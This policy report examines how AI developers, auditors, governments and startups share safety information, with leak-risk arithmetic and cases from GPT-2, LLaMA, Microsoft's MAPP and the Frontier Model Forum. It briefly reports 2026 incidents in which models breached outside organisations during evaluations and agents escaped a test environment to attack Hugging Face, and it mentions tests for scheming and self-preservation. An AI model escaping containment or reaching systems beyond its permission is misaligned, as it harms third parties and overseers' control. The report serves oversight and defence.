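| 200 | 15% | 87% | Over 99% |

The risk of a leak depends as much on how long the information must stay secret as on how many people receive it. If each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret in a given year, 200 recipients who must keep it for a month are less likely to leak it than six who must keep it for five years. To keep the yearly risk for 200 recipients as low as for six, each recipient's chance of leaking would have to fall to about 0.03 per cent.

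The result also depends on who counts as a recipient. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent per person, and each of six companies shows a document to 30 engineers, the combined yearly risk is 84 per cent. One careless member can add more risk than several careful ones. Five recipients at 1 per cent and a sixth at 20 per cent have a combined risk of 24 per cent.

In the earlier invented example, with harm at 300, restricted sharing is better than withholding only while the chance of a leak is below about 13 per cent. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the information in a year, a group reaches that threshold with its fifteenth member, though the threshold would be higher if the extra members increased the benefit. The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. At the same 1 per cent rate, growing from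 six recipients to ten would raise the yearly risk from about 6 to 10 per cent, provided the newcomers were as careful as the existing members.

Recipients are not really independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. If all members read documents on one server, a single break-in exposes everything, however small the group is. A 5 per cent yearly chance of such a break-in raises the risk for six recipients from 6 per cent to about 11 per cent.

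For a given p, the formula overestimates the chance of a leak when several recipients would leak for the same reason. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) counted at least 19 Chinese companies among MAPP's roughly 100 members. Twelve of them were official support units for a vulnerability database run by China's Ministry of State Security, and a 2021 regulation requires companies to report software flaws to the government within 48 hours. If each of the 19 had an independent 1 per cent risk of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 17 per cent. If they leaked only when one ministry decided to exploit a report, and the chance of that was 1 per cent, the chance of at least one leak would also be 1 per cent. The reporting duty probably raises p well above 1 per cent, and expelling one company would leave the others subject to it.

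A leak does the most damage while the information is still sensitive. If developers block a jailbreak after six months, making it harmless, the chance that at least one of 200 recipients leaks it before then is 63 per cent instead of 87, and for six recipients it is 3 per cent. Information can also stop being sensitive because someone outside the group makes the same discovery, as happened with GPT-2.

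### GPT-2 in 2019: no known leak

OpenAI let four research organisations study the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 while it was withholding that version from the public. It signed a non-commercial agreement with partners that received the model, and it published the agreement for others to reuse, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. The University of Oregon looked for bias in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect the model's output after the model had been trained further.

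The partnerships produced useful evidence. MIT Technology Review reported that collaborators at Cornell University found readers believed GPT-2's news articles nearly as often as New York Times articles. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the November 2019 announcement of the full model's publication, included their findings.

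No leak from a partner is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that the conditions worked. Four organisations each held a model for at most nine months, from February to November, which is equivalent to one recipient holding it for at most three years. Even if each organisation had a 10 per cent chance of leaking per year, the chance of no leak over that time would have been 73 per cent.

Secrecy was becoming less useful. By August, OpenAI had spoken with five organisations that had replicated the model since February, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*. Even if the four partners leaked nothing, a skilled team could build its own copy, although secrecy could still delay people who were unable to do so. OpenAI concluded that both the partnerships and the gradual release were worth repeating.

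### LLaMA in 2023: a proven leak within about a week

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers and people in government and civil society, approving applicants case by case. Approved applicants received the weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, so each had a complete working copy. The number of recipients is unclear.

On 3 March, one week after Meta began taking requests for access, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to the model's files, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). People noticed the leak without needing logs or tracers. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that one person asked Meta to add it to the model's official page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

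There is no serious doubt that Meta's model leaked, but it is less clear who leaked it. Analytics India Magazine claimed that the leaker had left in the files a unique identifier meant for tracing leaks, and that Meta had taken no visible action in the following days. If so, the identifier worked technically but did not deter the leaker. The claim needs better support than one magazine report.

If each recipient had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the model in a given year, Meta would have had to share it with about 3,600 people for there to be a 50 per cent chance of a leak in the first week. Either the group was very large or its members were much more likely to leak. Both are plausible. Many people in the field thought such models should be open, and uploading one anonymously carried little risk.

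Meta could have kept LLaMA's files on its own servers and let researchers query the model remotely. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had kept their newest models behind such interfaces. Remote access would have ruled out some research on the model's inner workings and on how it behaves after further training. Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers, but its approval process no longer controlled who could use LLaMA.

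### Microsoft's partner programme: one proven leak and two suspected ones

Microsoft started MAPP in 2008 because attackers were studying its monthly security updates to work out which flaws they repaired. Antivirus companies had to do the same analysis before they could protect customers who had not yet installed the update. MAPP gives these companies details of the flaws early. According to Van Horenbeeck, the details included a technical description, steps for recognising an attack, and often a sample file that triggers the flaw without doing anything malicious.

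On 13 March 2012 Microsoft patched a flaw in the software that lets people control a Windows computer remotely. Two days later it learned of public code that could crash unpatched machines. Wee (2012) wrote in *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* that the details of the code appeared to match what Microsoft had sent to MAPP members.

Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had found the flaw, recognised his own work in the code. Computerwoche's *Microsoft blames security info-sharing program for attack code leak* reports that he sent a specially built data packet in May 2011 to the Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, and that the initiative passed it to Microsoft that August. The public file contained the same packet, along with a Microsoft case number. According to Darknet, Auriemma was sure of the match because he had added unique elements to the packet.

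Those elements inadvertently pointed to Microsoft or someone it had shared with, but they couldn't show which MAPP member was responsible, because every member may have received the same file. On 3 May Microsoft announced that a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had breached its confidentiality agreement, and removed the company from the programme. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak* reported that Microsoft would not explain how it had identified DPTech or what exactly the company had done. This is the best-established leak in the programme's history, although outsiders have only Microsoft's word for who caused it.

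The short embargo limited the damage, because customers who had installed the update were already safe when the code appeared. Microsoft also tightened its controls, but Wee's *MAPP Update* (2012) does not describe the changes. When Microsoft widened the programme in 2013, it gave the larger group general threat information, such as malicious web addresses, instead of details of unpatched flaws. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft expands bug info-sharing programme* reported that Microsoft accepted that more recipients meant more risk, but considered this material less volatile.

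Later cases are less certain. In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email servers before a worldwide hacking campaign, according to Claims Journal.

In 2025 attackers breached more than 400 organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. A Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated the weakness at a hacking contest in Berlin in mid-May. Microsoft told members of its Active Protections Program (MAPP) about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and saw the first attempts to exploit them on 7 July, a day before the planned patch. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative called a leak by a member "the likeliest scenario" (Babu, *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert*).

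Childs knows this field well, but his own organisation, the Initiative, ran the contest, so it also knew about the flaw early and isn't a disinterested witness. The timing suggests a leak but doesn't prove one. If attackers working independently were equally likely to strike on any day from the contest to the day before the repair, there was about a one in four chance that they would strike after Microsoft first notified members. The Wire China reported that at least three Chinese groups attacked on the same day, which experts regarded as a further sign of a leak, but one of the groups could also have found the flaw and told the others. Microsoft said only that it had "multiple working theories", and it has published no finding that a member leaked anything.

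In July 2025, Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to members of its information-sharing programme in countries where they must report flaws to the government. They would instead get a general written description when the public fix was released. Under the current terms, which are slightly more generous, these members get general information six hours before the monthly update. Other companies can get technical guidance 24 hours ahead, or five days ahead once they have a good record.

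The new rule responds to a risk that many members share, so Microsoft doesn't need to prove that any one of them leaked. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu were still on Microsoft's list of partners in 2026. These companies' customers now wait longer for protection, even if the company serving them has never leaked anything.

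## How safety practice passes between AI companies

Microsoft's programme sends information one way, from Microsoft to about 100 other companies. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) runs the main channel between AI developers, and each of its six members can both send and receive information. Safety practice also passes between companies when they test each other's models, when one auditor works for several of them, and when staff change jobs.

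### The Frontier Model Forum's channel

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may share information through the channel only if it belongs to one of three categories, which the Forum defined when members signed their agreement in March 2025.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data |
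| Threats | Attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Who the attackers are, how they attack, the technical traces they leave |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, acting without human control |

The third category could give the earliest warning. In June 2026 the FMF's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a US House committee that the hacking skills of the newest models had followed a long-standing trend and should not have surprised anyone (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). If he is right, when one developer finds a dangerous ability in its latest model, the others can probably expect to find it in theirs.

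The FMF keeps the categories narrow so that the channel connects the teams that build defences against these particular risks. It warns that a vague mandate gives those teams too many reports they can't use.

Lawyers and technical experts from the member companies spent about a year working out what members could share and what legal protection they needed. The FMF says the resulting system lets members speak candidly while protecting their intellectual property and complying with competition law. It has not published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell how quickly a member should pass on a warning, who settles disputes, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) described the details of the agreement's implementation and use as unclear. The FMF has since published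 the list of covered uses and two short accounts of the first year, which clarify only some of those details.

Those accounts are the only evidence of results, and they come from the members' own association, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Besides collections of jailbreaks, members exchanged what the FMF calls enhanced safety protocols. The FMF also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts about biology and computer security. This last claim is the most substantial, because outsiders could one day examine the guidance and data. The FMF could make its other claims easier to believe, without revealing secrets, by stating how many items members shared in each category, how long they took to share them and how many led a recipient to change something.

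The agreement is voluntary, so a member may be able to take information from the channel without contributing any. In a simple model of when this would benefit the member, each of the six members finds one useful item per round. A member who shares an item loses c, in staff time, legal risk and lost advantage, and each of the other five gains b. Members value each later round at 90 per cent of the one before, and they expel anyone they catch withholding an item.

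| Chance per round of catching a member that holds back | Highest cost at which sharing still pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5b |
| 10% | 2.4b |
| 1% | 0.4b |

If members always notice when a company withholds information, it will accept a loss several times the benefit to any one competitor in order to keep receiving information from the other five. If they almost never notice, it will share only what it loses little by giving away. In practice, a company that keeps a jailbreak to itself is hard to catch, since the others would have to find the same jailbreak and then learn that the company already knew about it. The figures are invented, but they give a reason to expect the channel to carry many of attackers' technical traces and few accounts of members' own mistakes.

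The FMF, which still had the same six members when Meserole testified in June, plans a pilot with developers outside its membership. SpaceXAI would be an obvious candidate, since Barton-Cooper got an automated reply when he reported a jailbreak there. The FMF also wants to open more channels with governments and distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish.

### Intelligence about copied models

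The best-documented use of the channel concerns model copying. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, which is much cheaper than building an equally good one from scratch. Companies often do this with their own models, and some let customers do it for products that don't compete with theirs. Distillation is adversarial when someone does it against the provider's terms of service, usually by sending huge numbers of requests.

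In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) to detect attempts to copy their models and identify who was behind them. OpenAI confirmed taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment. Two months earlier, Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities.

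Meserole argues that copying is a security problem because distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. He says a foreign state can use distillation to speed up its own AI programme and then attack American targets. If the copier also releases the student model openly, criminals anywhere can use it without those safeguards.

The companies also have a clear commercial motive. According to one person familiar with the findings, US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley's AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit. Most Chinese developers release open-weight models, which are cheaper to use, and the American companies need paying customers to cover their spending on data centres.

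A hypothetical copy that kept every safeguard of the original helps separate the motives. It would take just as many customers from the American companies, but criminals would gain much less from it. Meserole's worry about foreign states would remain, because a state that controls a model can remove the safeguards itself. How serious that worry is depends on how much of the copiers' progress comes from distillation, and the three companies had published no evidence on that by April. They can count suspicious requests, but the count doesn't measure what the student model learned.

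The FMF's rules allow members to use threat information only for safety and security. Blocking accounts that extract a model's knowledge of hacking clearly qualifies, but the same detection software also blocks accounts that extract the model's skill at writing marketing copy, which is commercial defence. Sharing information about extraction therefore probably serves both safety and commercial purposes, with a larger commercial part than when members exchange jailbreaks.

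The exchange is also weak evidence that the channel works for information that is harder to share. Stopping an outsider from copying benefits every member and doesn't require any of them to admit a failure, so the cost c in the model above is close to zero or even negative. Even so, people familiar with the matter said the exchange remained limited because the companies were unsure what competition law allowed.

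### The 2025 tests of each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic learned about each other's models more directly in early summer 2025, when each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's released models. Both companies published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) reports its own. The table also draws on Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* for the list of models and on Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* for OpenAI's tests.

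| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Behaviour tested | Flattering users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, helping with misuse, ability to undermine safety tests and oversight | Following the right instruction when two conflict, resisting jailbreaks, inventing facts, scheming |
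| Main findings | o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse | Claude generally handled conflicting instructions well and often declined to answer when it was unsure |

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, both switched off some external safeguards to see how the models themselves behaved. The results therefore don't show what ordinary customers could have got from these products. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, both companies found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1.

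A company usually builds its tests around failures it has seen in its own models and has since tried to correct, so its own models should have an advantage on those tests. This makes it more significant that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did at least as well as Claude on Anthropic's tests. It also makes a poor result for another company's model harder to interpret.

The exercise was more useful for sharing test methods than for catching dangerous models. It covered only models that the public was already using, and by the time the reports came out OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it said was much less prone to flattery and invented facts. But each company could see which behaviours the other chose to test for and how it set up the tests. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted the industry to set a standard for this kind of collaboration despite competing for money, staff and users. According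 to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, which summarises his interview, the tests were meant to find blind spots in each company's own evaluations.

Another advantage of publishing in parallel was that neither company could suppress the other's findings. It may also have encouraged politeness, since each company knew the other was about to publish findings about its models.

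Such arrangements last only as long as both sides want them. In the month the reports appeared, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. Routine mutual testing would need a right of access for safety work that continues during commercial disputes.

### Auditors and staff as carriers

An outside auditor that works for several companies sees how each solves the same problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors check developers' safety claims using confidential material, including training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. It defines four levels of assurance. It recommends the first, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the second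 level, auditors see more confidential material and rely less on the company's word. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

Evaluators have already begun to work inside companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers give organisations such as METR continuing, employee-like access. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this as the first of his three steps for slowing AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to giving such access, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. METR was already receiving internal material from OpenAI and has employee-level access at Anthropic, so it can now compare the two companies' practices from the inside.

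METR can pass on some of what it learns from one company to another without breaching confidentiality. If it sees a good way of monitoring agents at one company, it can check whether the other does the same and criticise it if not. It can also improve its own tests before using them with the next client, or publish general advice. It usually can't disclose that a named competitor had an accident last week, even though that might be the most useful thing it knows.

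An auditor that tells one client about a failure at another may reveal which company failed, even if it withholds the name. If the auditor has only two clients, the recipient knows immediately. If it has six, a recipient with no other clues has a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly. An auditor with many clients can therefore share more, but it also holds more companies' secrets in one place. Contracts could allow auditors to share the cause of a failure and its remedy after a fixed delay, with identifying details removed.

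More AI companies are about to be audited. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and independent assessment. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Under the accord, the signatories will also meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These meetings could bring safety practice to Nvidia and SpaceXAI, which don't belong to the FMF. Amazon and Microsoft are FMF members but did not sign the accord.

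Staff who change companies also take knowledge with them, especially knowledge that nobody has written down. An engineer who has run safety reviews for three years knows which questions help find problems and which only add paperwork. She can use that judgement at a new employer without revealing confidential documents, but she can't lawfully take the old employer's jailbreak collection. Hiring favours rich companies, since top researchers were being offered packages worth $100 million in 2025. It is also a slow way to spread knowledge, because a team learns only when someone joins it.

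Staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit can have a conflict of interest. For example, an auditor who hopes for a job at the company may go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods in both directions. These periods also delay the spread of good practice, which is a considerable drawback in a field with so few experienced people. The delay seems justified for an auditor's lead staff, whose judgement outsiders must trust, but less so for a junior engineer who writes test software.

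### Centres for a whole sector

In cybersecurity, industries share warnings through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). A bank that notices a new attack tells its industry's centre, which checks the report and warns other banks, often without naming the bank that reported it. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a similar centre for AI, and Hindustan Times described countering adversarial distillation as part of the centre's purpose.

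Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels, such as the industry centres, the FMF's own agreement and the private arrangements that many developers have with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He argues that building on trusted relationships is faster than creating a new institution. He has a point about speed, since people are reluctant to send embarrassing reports to strangers. But he runs the FMF, and each of these channels has a gap. A centre for banks can warn its members that criminals are using AI to attack them, but it has no particular way to reach the engineers who could change the model. The FMF reaches those engineers, but at only six companies. Warnings shared under a private arrangement between one developer and the government reach other developers only if officials pass them on.

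A new centre would therefore be most useful for connecting these groups. If a hospital group found that attackers were using a jailbroken model, the centre could adapt the report for each audience, telling the developer how the model was being misused, other developers what to look for, and other hospitals how to defend themselves. The centre would be much less useful if it concentrated on protecting American companies from being copied.

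### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also want a body that sets rules for how developers test their models. They had discussed it before Amodei's public call for coordination on 12 September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

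Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Drawing on other press reports, Stan (2026) lists three planned functions in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*: setting standards for testing models before release, setting standards for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. The incident-reporting standards would matter most for passing on lessons, if the authority shared what it learned with other developers. Certification would affect how the auditors described above work, because the authority could require them to share anonymous findings or forbid them from doing so.

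The companies modelled the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA's power comes from the law, which requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join. FINRA can fine or expel members, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises its work. The AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order that would have provided it failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They are going ahead without it and haven't said what enforcement powers the authority would have. Expulsion from FINRA generally puts a broker out of business, whereas an AI developer expelled from a voluntary organization would lose some reputation but could go on releasing models.

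Membership is also unsettled. Only three of the FMF's six members are known to be behind the plan. If the authority admits only the largest developers, smaller ones will have no part in writing its standards, but if it admits everyone, members with little at stake could vote for weak rules. A standard that relies on monitoring how customers use a model also can't apply to open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Bill Gates said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised the approach.

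The authority appears to be still in preparation. Some accounts describe it as already launched, but the better-sourced reporting supports only a plan. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people familiar with the matter who hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, none of the three companies appears to have announced a launch, and no major news organisation appears to have reported one.

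### Whether a private warning could have prevented the 2026 breaches

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reached outside organisations' systems during safety evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly. OpenAI had a related failure in July, when about 1,200 agents escaped a closed test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. A private warning between the companies after the first case might have prevented some of the later ones.

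Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases can be put in chronological order. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) gives Anthropic's dates, and OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident gives most of the other dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the evaluations in which Anthropic's models breached three organisations |
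| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents probably carried it out |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three breaches |

Holland & Knight calls the OpenAI incident the first verifiable case of a major developer losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. It was the first to become public, but Anthropic's earliest case came at least ten weeks before it, which is ample time for one safety team to tell another to check its test environments.

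However, these dates don't show when Anthropic first recognised a breach, and it couldn't have warned anyone before then. Between that day and 30 July, Anthropic could have privately told other developers about a danger they had no other way of learning about. After 30 July everyone could read about the danger in the news, so a private message would have added only detail. If Anthropic found its April case in late July, while searching old records after the Hugging Face attack, it had only a few days to give a useful warning, and private sharing could have prevented almost nothing. If it knew in April, it had about three months, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during that time.

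The cases at Meta and Google have to be judged the same way, by when each evaluation ran, not when the company disclosed it. A breach disclosed in the autumn may have happened in the spring, before anyone could have given a warning.

How much an early warning helps also depends on the cause of the incident. A message as short as "check that your tests can't reach real systems" directly addresses a misconfigured evaluation. It would probably have done less to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to contain them. OpenAI might have responded to a warning by watching its agents more closely and stopping them sooner, but that is far from certain.

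It is also doubtful whether the FMF's agreement covers such a warning. A badly configured test is a staff mistake, not a flaw in a model or a threat to one. It could count as a capability of concern if the model showed it could hack real organisations, but a busy engineer might not think to report it as one. The FMF has argued that near misses belong in voluntary channels, and it has no role in mandatory incident reporting. A fourth category for failures in how members test and run their models would remove the doubt. The FMF does not publish what passes through the channel, so it is unknown whether members exchanged any warning about these cases.

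Developers could safely publish the general lesson from the breaches, like the checklist for safe evaluations, but a private channel is faster. Before publishing, a company has to inform the organisations its model broke into, repair the fault and consult its lawyers, which may take weeks. It could privately tell five other safety teams on the first day that one of its tests had reached a real system, without saying which system or how.

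Once such reports are collected, someone has to turn them into advice that others can use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries and treats learning after a report as a separate design question, along with how to handle near misses and whether a regulator or another agency should run the system. The six signatories of the White House accord have a reason to share what they learn. Each is due to announce by 31 December 2026 a process for ensuring that its models don't access outside systems in unexpected ways, and at least four of them have had a model do this.

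## How safety practice reaches universities and startups, and whom it leaves out

The companies that signed the White House accord have safety teams, lawyers and their own frontier models to study. A university group or startup usually lacks most of these, so it may be unable to use a warning that a large developer could act on within a day.

### What small organisations lack

Academics can query a hosted model like any other customer, but they can't see the developer's internal test results or the logs of an agent that misbehaved. If the model starts refusing more requests, a university team can't tell whether the developer retrained it or added a new filter. Universities are also short of computing power. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that some advanced safety research needs a lot of it because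 the models are so large. A university can study a smaller open-weight model instead, but a method that works there may fail on a large model.

A startup can inspect the open-weight model it adapts, but has few people to do it. An engineer with other duties often handles security, and the company pays a lawyer for each contract review. To join a group such as the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a startup would have to accept terms that the large members' lawyers had already settled. Universities have lawyers, but they may have to consider export law before a foreign student sees a restricted result.

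### The channels that reach them

Open evaluation tools have the widest reach because nobody checks who uses them. The UK AI Security Institute released one called Inspect in 2024, and a student can use the same software as a government tester. A researcher supplies a set of tasks, a method for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the answers, and the software runs the test and records each step. According to Bucknall and colleagues, a network of government AI safety institutes used Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot in a joint pilot exercise.

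Anthropic released Petri, another open tool, in October 2025. The user describes a situation in plain language, one AI model acts it out with the model being tested, and another grades the conversation. Users pay to run several models for each test, though this is usually much cheaper than hiring human testers. Anyone can download Inspect or Petri without registering, so there is no full count of their users. Both tools give users a way to test models. A startup might learn from Petri that its model sometimes deceives customers, but it would not learn which fixes other companies have tried.

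The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, launched a consortium on AI safety in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including universities, startups and the largest AI companies. Members sign a research agreement with NIST and help develop guidance on topics such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. The consortium's size helps it spread guidance but makes it unsuitable for sharing secrets, because any member could leak them. In June 2025 the US government turned the AI Safety Institute, the NIST body behind the consortium, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The founding membership shows how many organisations wanted to take part, but not how many have since changed a test or procedure.

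AI companies also support outside researchers directly. OpenAI gives some of them credits to use its models, and Anthropic runs a fellowship that pays people to do safety research for several months under its staff's guidance. Fellows can learn unwritten judgement that otherwise spreads only when staff change jobs, but each fellow needs a supervisor's time, so the number of fellows stays small.

The Toronto company Cohere has reached more people with a looser arrangement. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said in an undated statement on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website that Cohere's research arm had built a community of over 1,500 independent researchers in 107 countries. He said the arm also gave research grants and had supported more than 25 papers in a year. Such a community suits open research on evaluation and interpretability, which needs no vetting.

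In all these company programmes, the company chooses whom to help. A researcher who hopes for a second grant from a company has a reason to soften her criticism of it.

Public money reduces that dependence. Bucknall and colleagues describe governments beginning to build computing facilities for academics, such as the pilot of the National AI Research Resource in the United States. This helps a university run large experiments on open-weight models but doesn't give it access to a company's records. In October 2026 the British government gave the AI Security Institute another £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls the institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models. The new money is for the institute's own testing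 and research, so universities and startups benefit mainly from what it publishes or commissions.

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The same British announcement included an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will bring companies and academics into one organisation. It will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccine and treatment development. The lab will be an independent non-profit with its own scientific advisory committee, according to the government's description, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer.

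| Contributor | What it has promised |
|---|---|
| British government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, and trusted access through its Rosalind programme |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration, with trusted access to models a possibility |
| Basecamp Research, a British life sciences company | Access to its biology models and its expertise |

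One of the harder problems in verification is vetting researchers who have no record with OpenAI or Anthropic, such as a biologist at a small university. The lab could solve this by checking her once and letting her use restricted models inside its own systems. It is not known whether the lab will do this. The government said the lab would work with academic institutions but had not yet named the advisory committee, and Eastern Eye reported that details of the lab's remit and operations had not yet emerged. The lab is new and has no record of serving researchers.

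Up to two-thirds of the promised £300 million would come from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely as credits for their own products. Credits are worth less to the lab than cash, because it can't spend them on staff or a competitor's models. They also cost the companies less than face value if they have spare computing capacity. The arrangement gives the lab better models than a university could afford, but it would be awkward for the lab to publish a harsh assessment of a company whose models its scientists use every day.

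Little of this is safety practice, meaning knowledge of how to test a model or respond when its safeguards fail. The lab's initial work is defence against disease, so safety practice would spread through the lab mainly as a by-product, for instance if Anthropic's support staff taught the lab's biologists how to keep an AI agent away from dangerous laboratory data.

### A startup with 15 people

Suppose a 15-person startup downloads an open-weight model, trains it further on technical manuals and sells it as an assistant for hospital laboratories. The startup runs the model on rented computers, so customers never receive a copy. The startup needs to know whether the training weakened the model's safeguards, whether attackers can make the assistant give dangerous advice, and what to do if they succeed.

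| Task | Available from public sources | Available only to a verified member | Beyond the startup even if told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Inspect, Petri, the MLCommons practice prompts | Private test questions on weapons, the best methods of bringing out a model's full ability | Trials comparing what people can do with and without the model |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Published techniques, broad categories of attack | Exact prompts that work now | Repairing every other copy of the original model |
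| Watching for misuse | General advice on what to record | Technical traces of current attackers | Human review of alerts at all hours |
| Handling incidents | METR's sample safety framework, checklists for safe tests | Other companies' near misses | A full investigation of a serious break-in using its own staff |

The startup could do much of its safety work with the material in the public column. Its engineers could run the same tests on the original and adapted models, and any drop in refusals would show what the further training had damaged. They should repeat the tests after every round of training. None of this requires anyone's approval, and a careful engineer could set up a basic version in a few weeks.

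The second column is mostly hypothetical, because no scheme now offers a startup everything in it, and the FMF's planned pilot with non-members will begin with other frontier developers. The startup would most miss elicitation techniques, which may be the least obvious item. Bucknall and colleagues explain that testers use these techniques to bring out a model's best performance. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. A startup that doesn't know the best current techniques may test its assistant and wrongly conclude that it is harmless. The techniques are sensitive because they also help people build more capable systems.

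The last column follows from simple arithmetic. An employee covers about 35 of the 168 hours in a week once holidays are counted, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes nearly five employees, a third of the company. If the assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day and a filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, someone has to read 200 false alarms, which takes ten hours a day at three minutes each. Getting a large developer's whole monitoring manual would not reduce the staff time the startup needs.

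The startup could buy services for some of the safety work it can't do itself. A cloud provider might run the filter, a security firm might answer alerts at night, and a neutral tester could try a secret collection of jailbreaks on the assistant. For a company this small, a service is often more useful than a document. It also leaves the startup with less secret material to protect, which matters because that job would fall to the same engineer who already reads the alerts.

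### The complaint that safety rules protect the leaders

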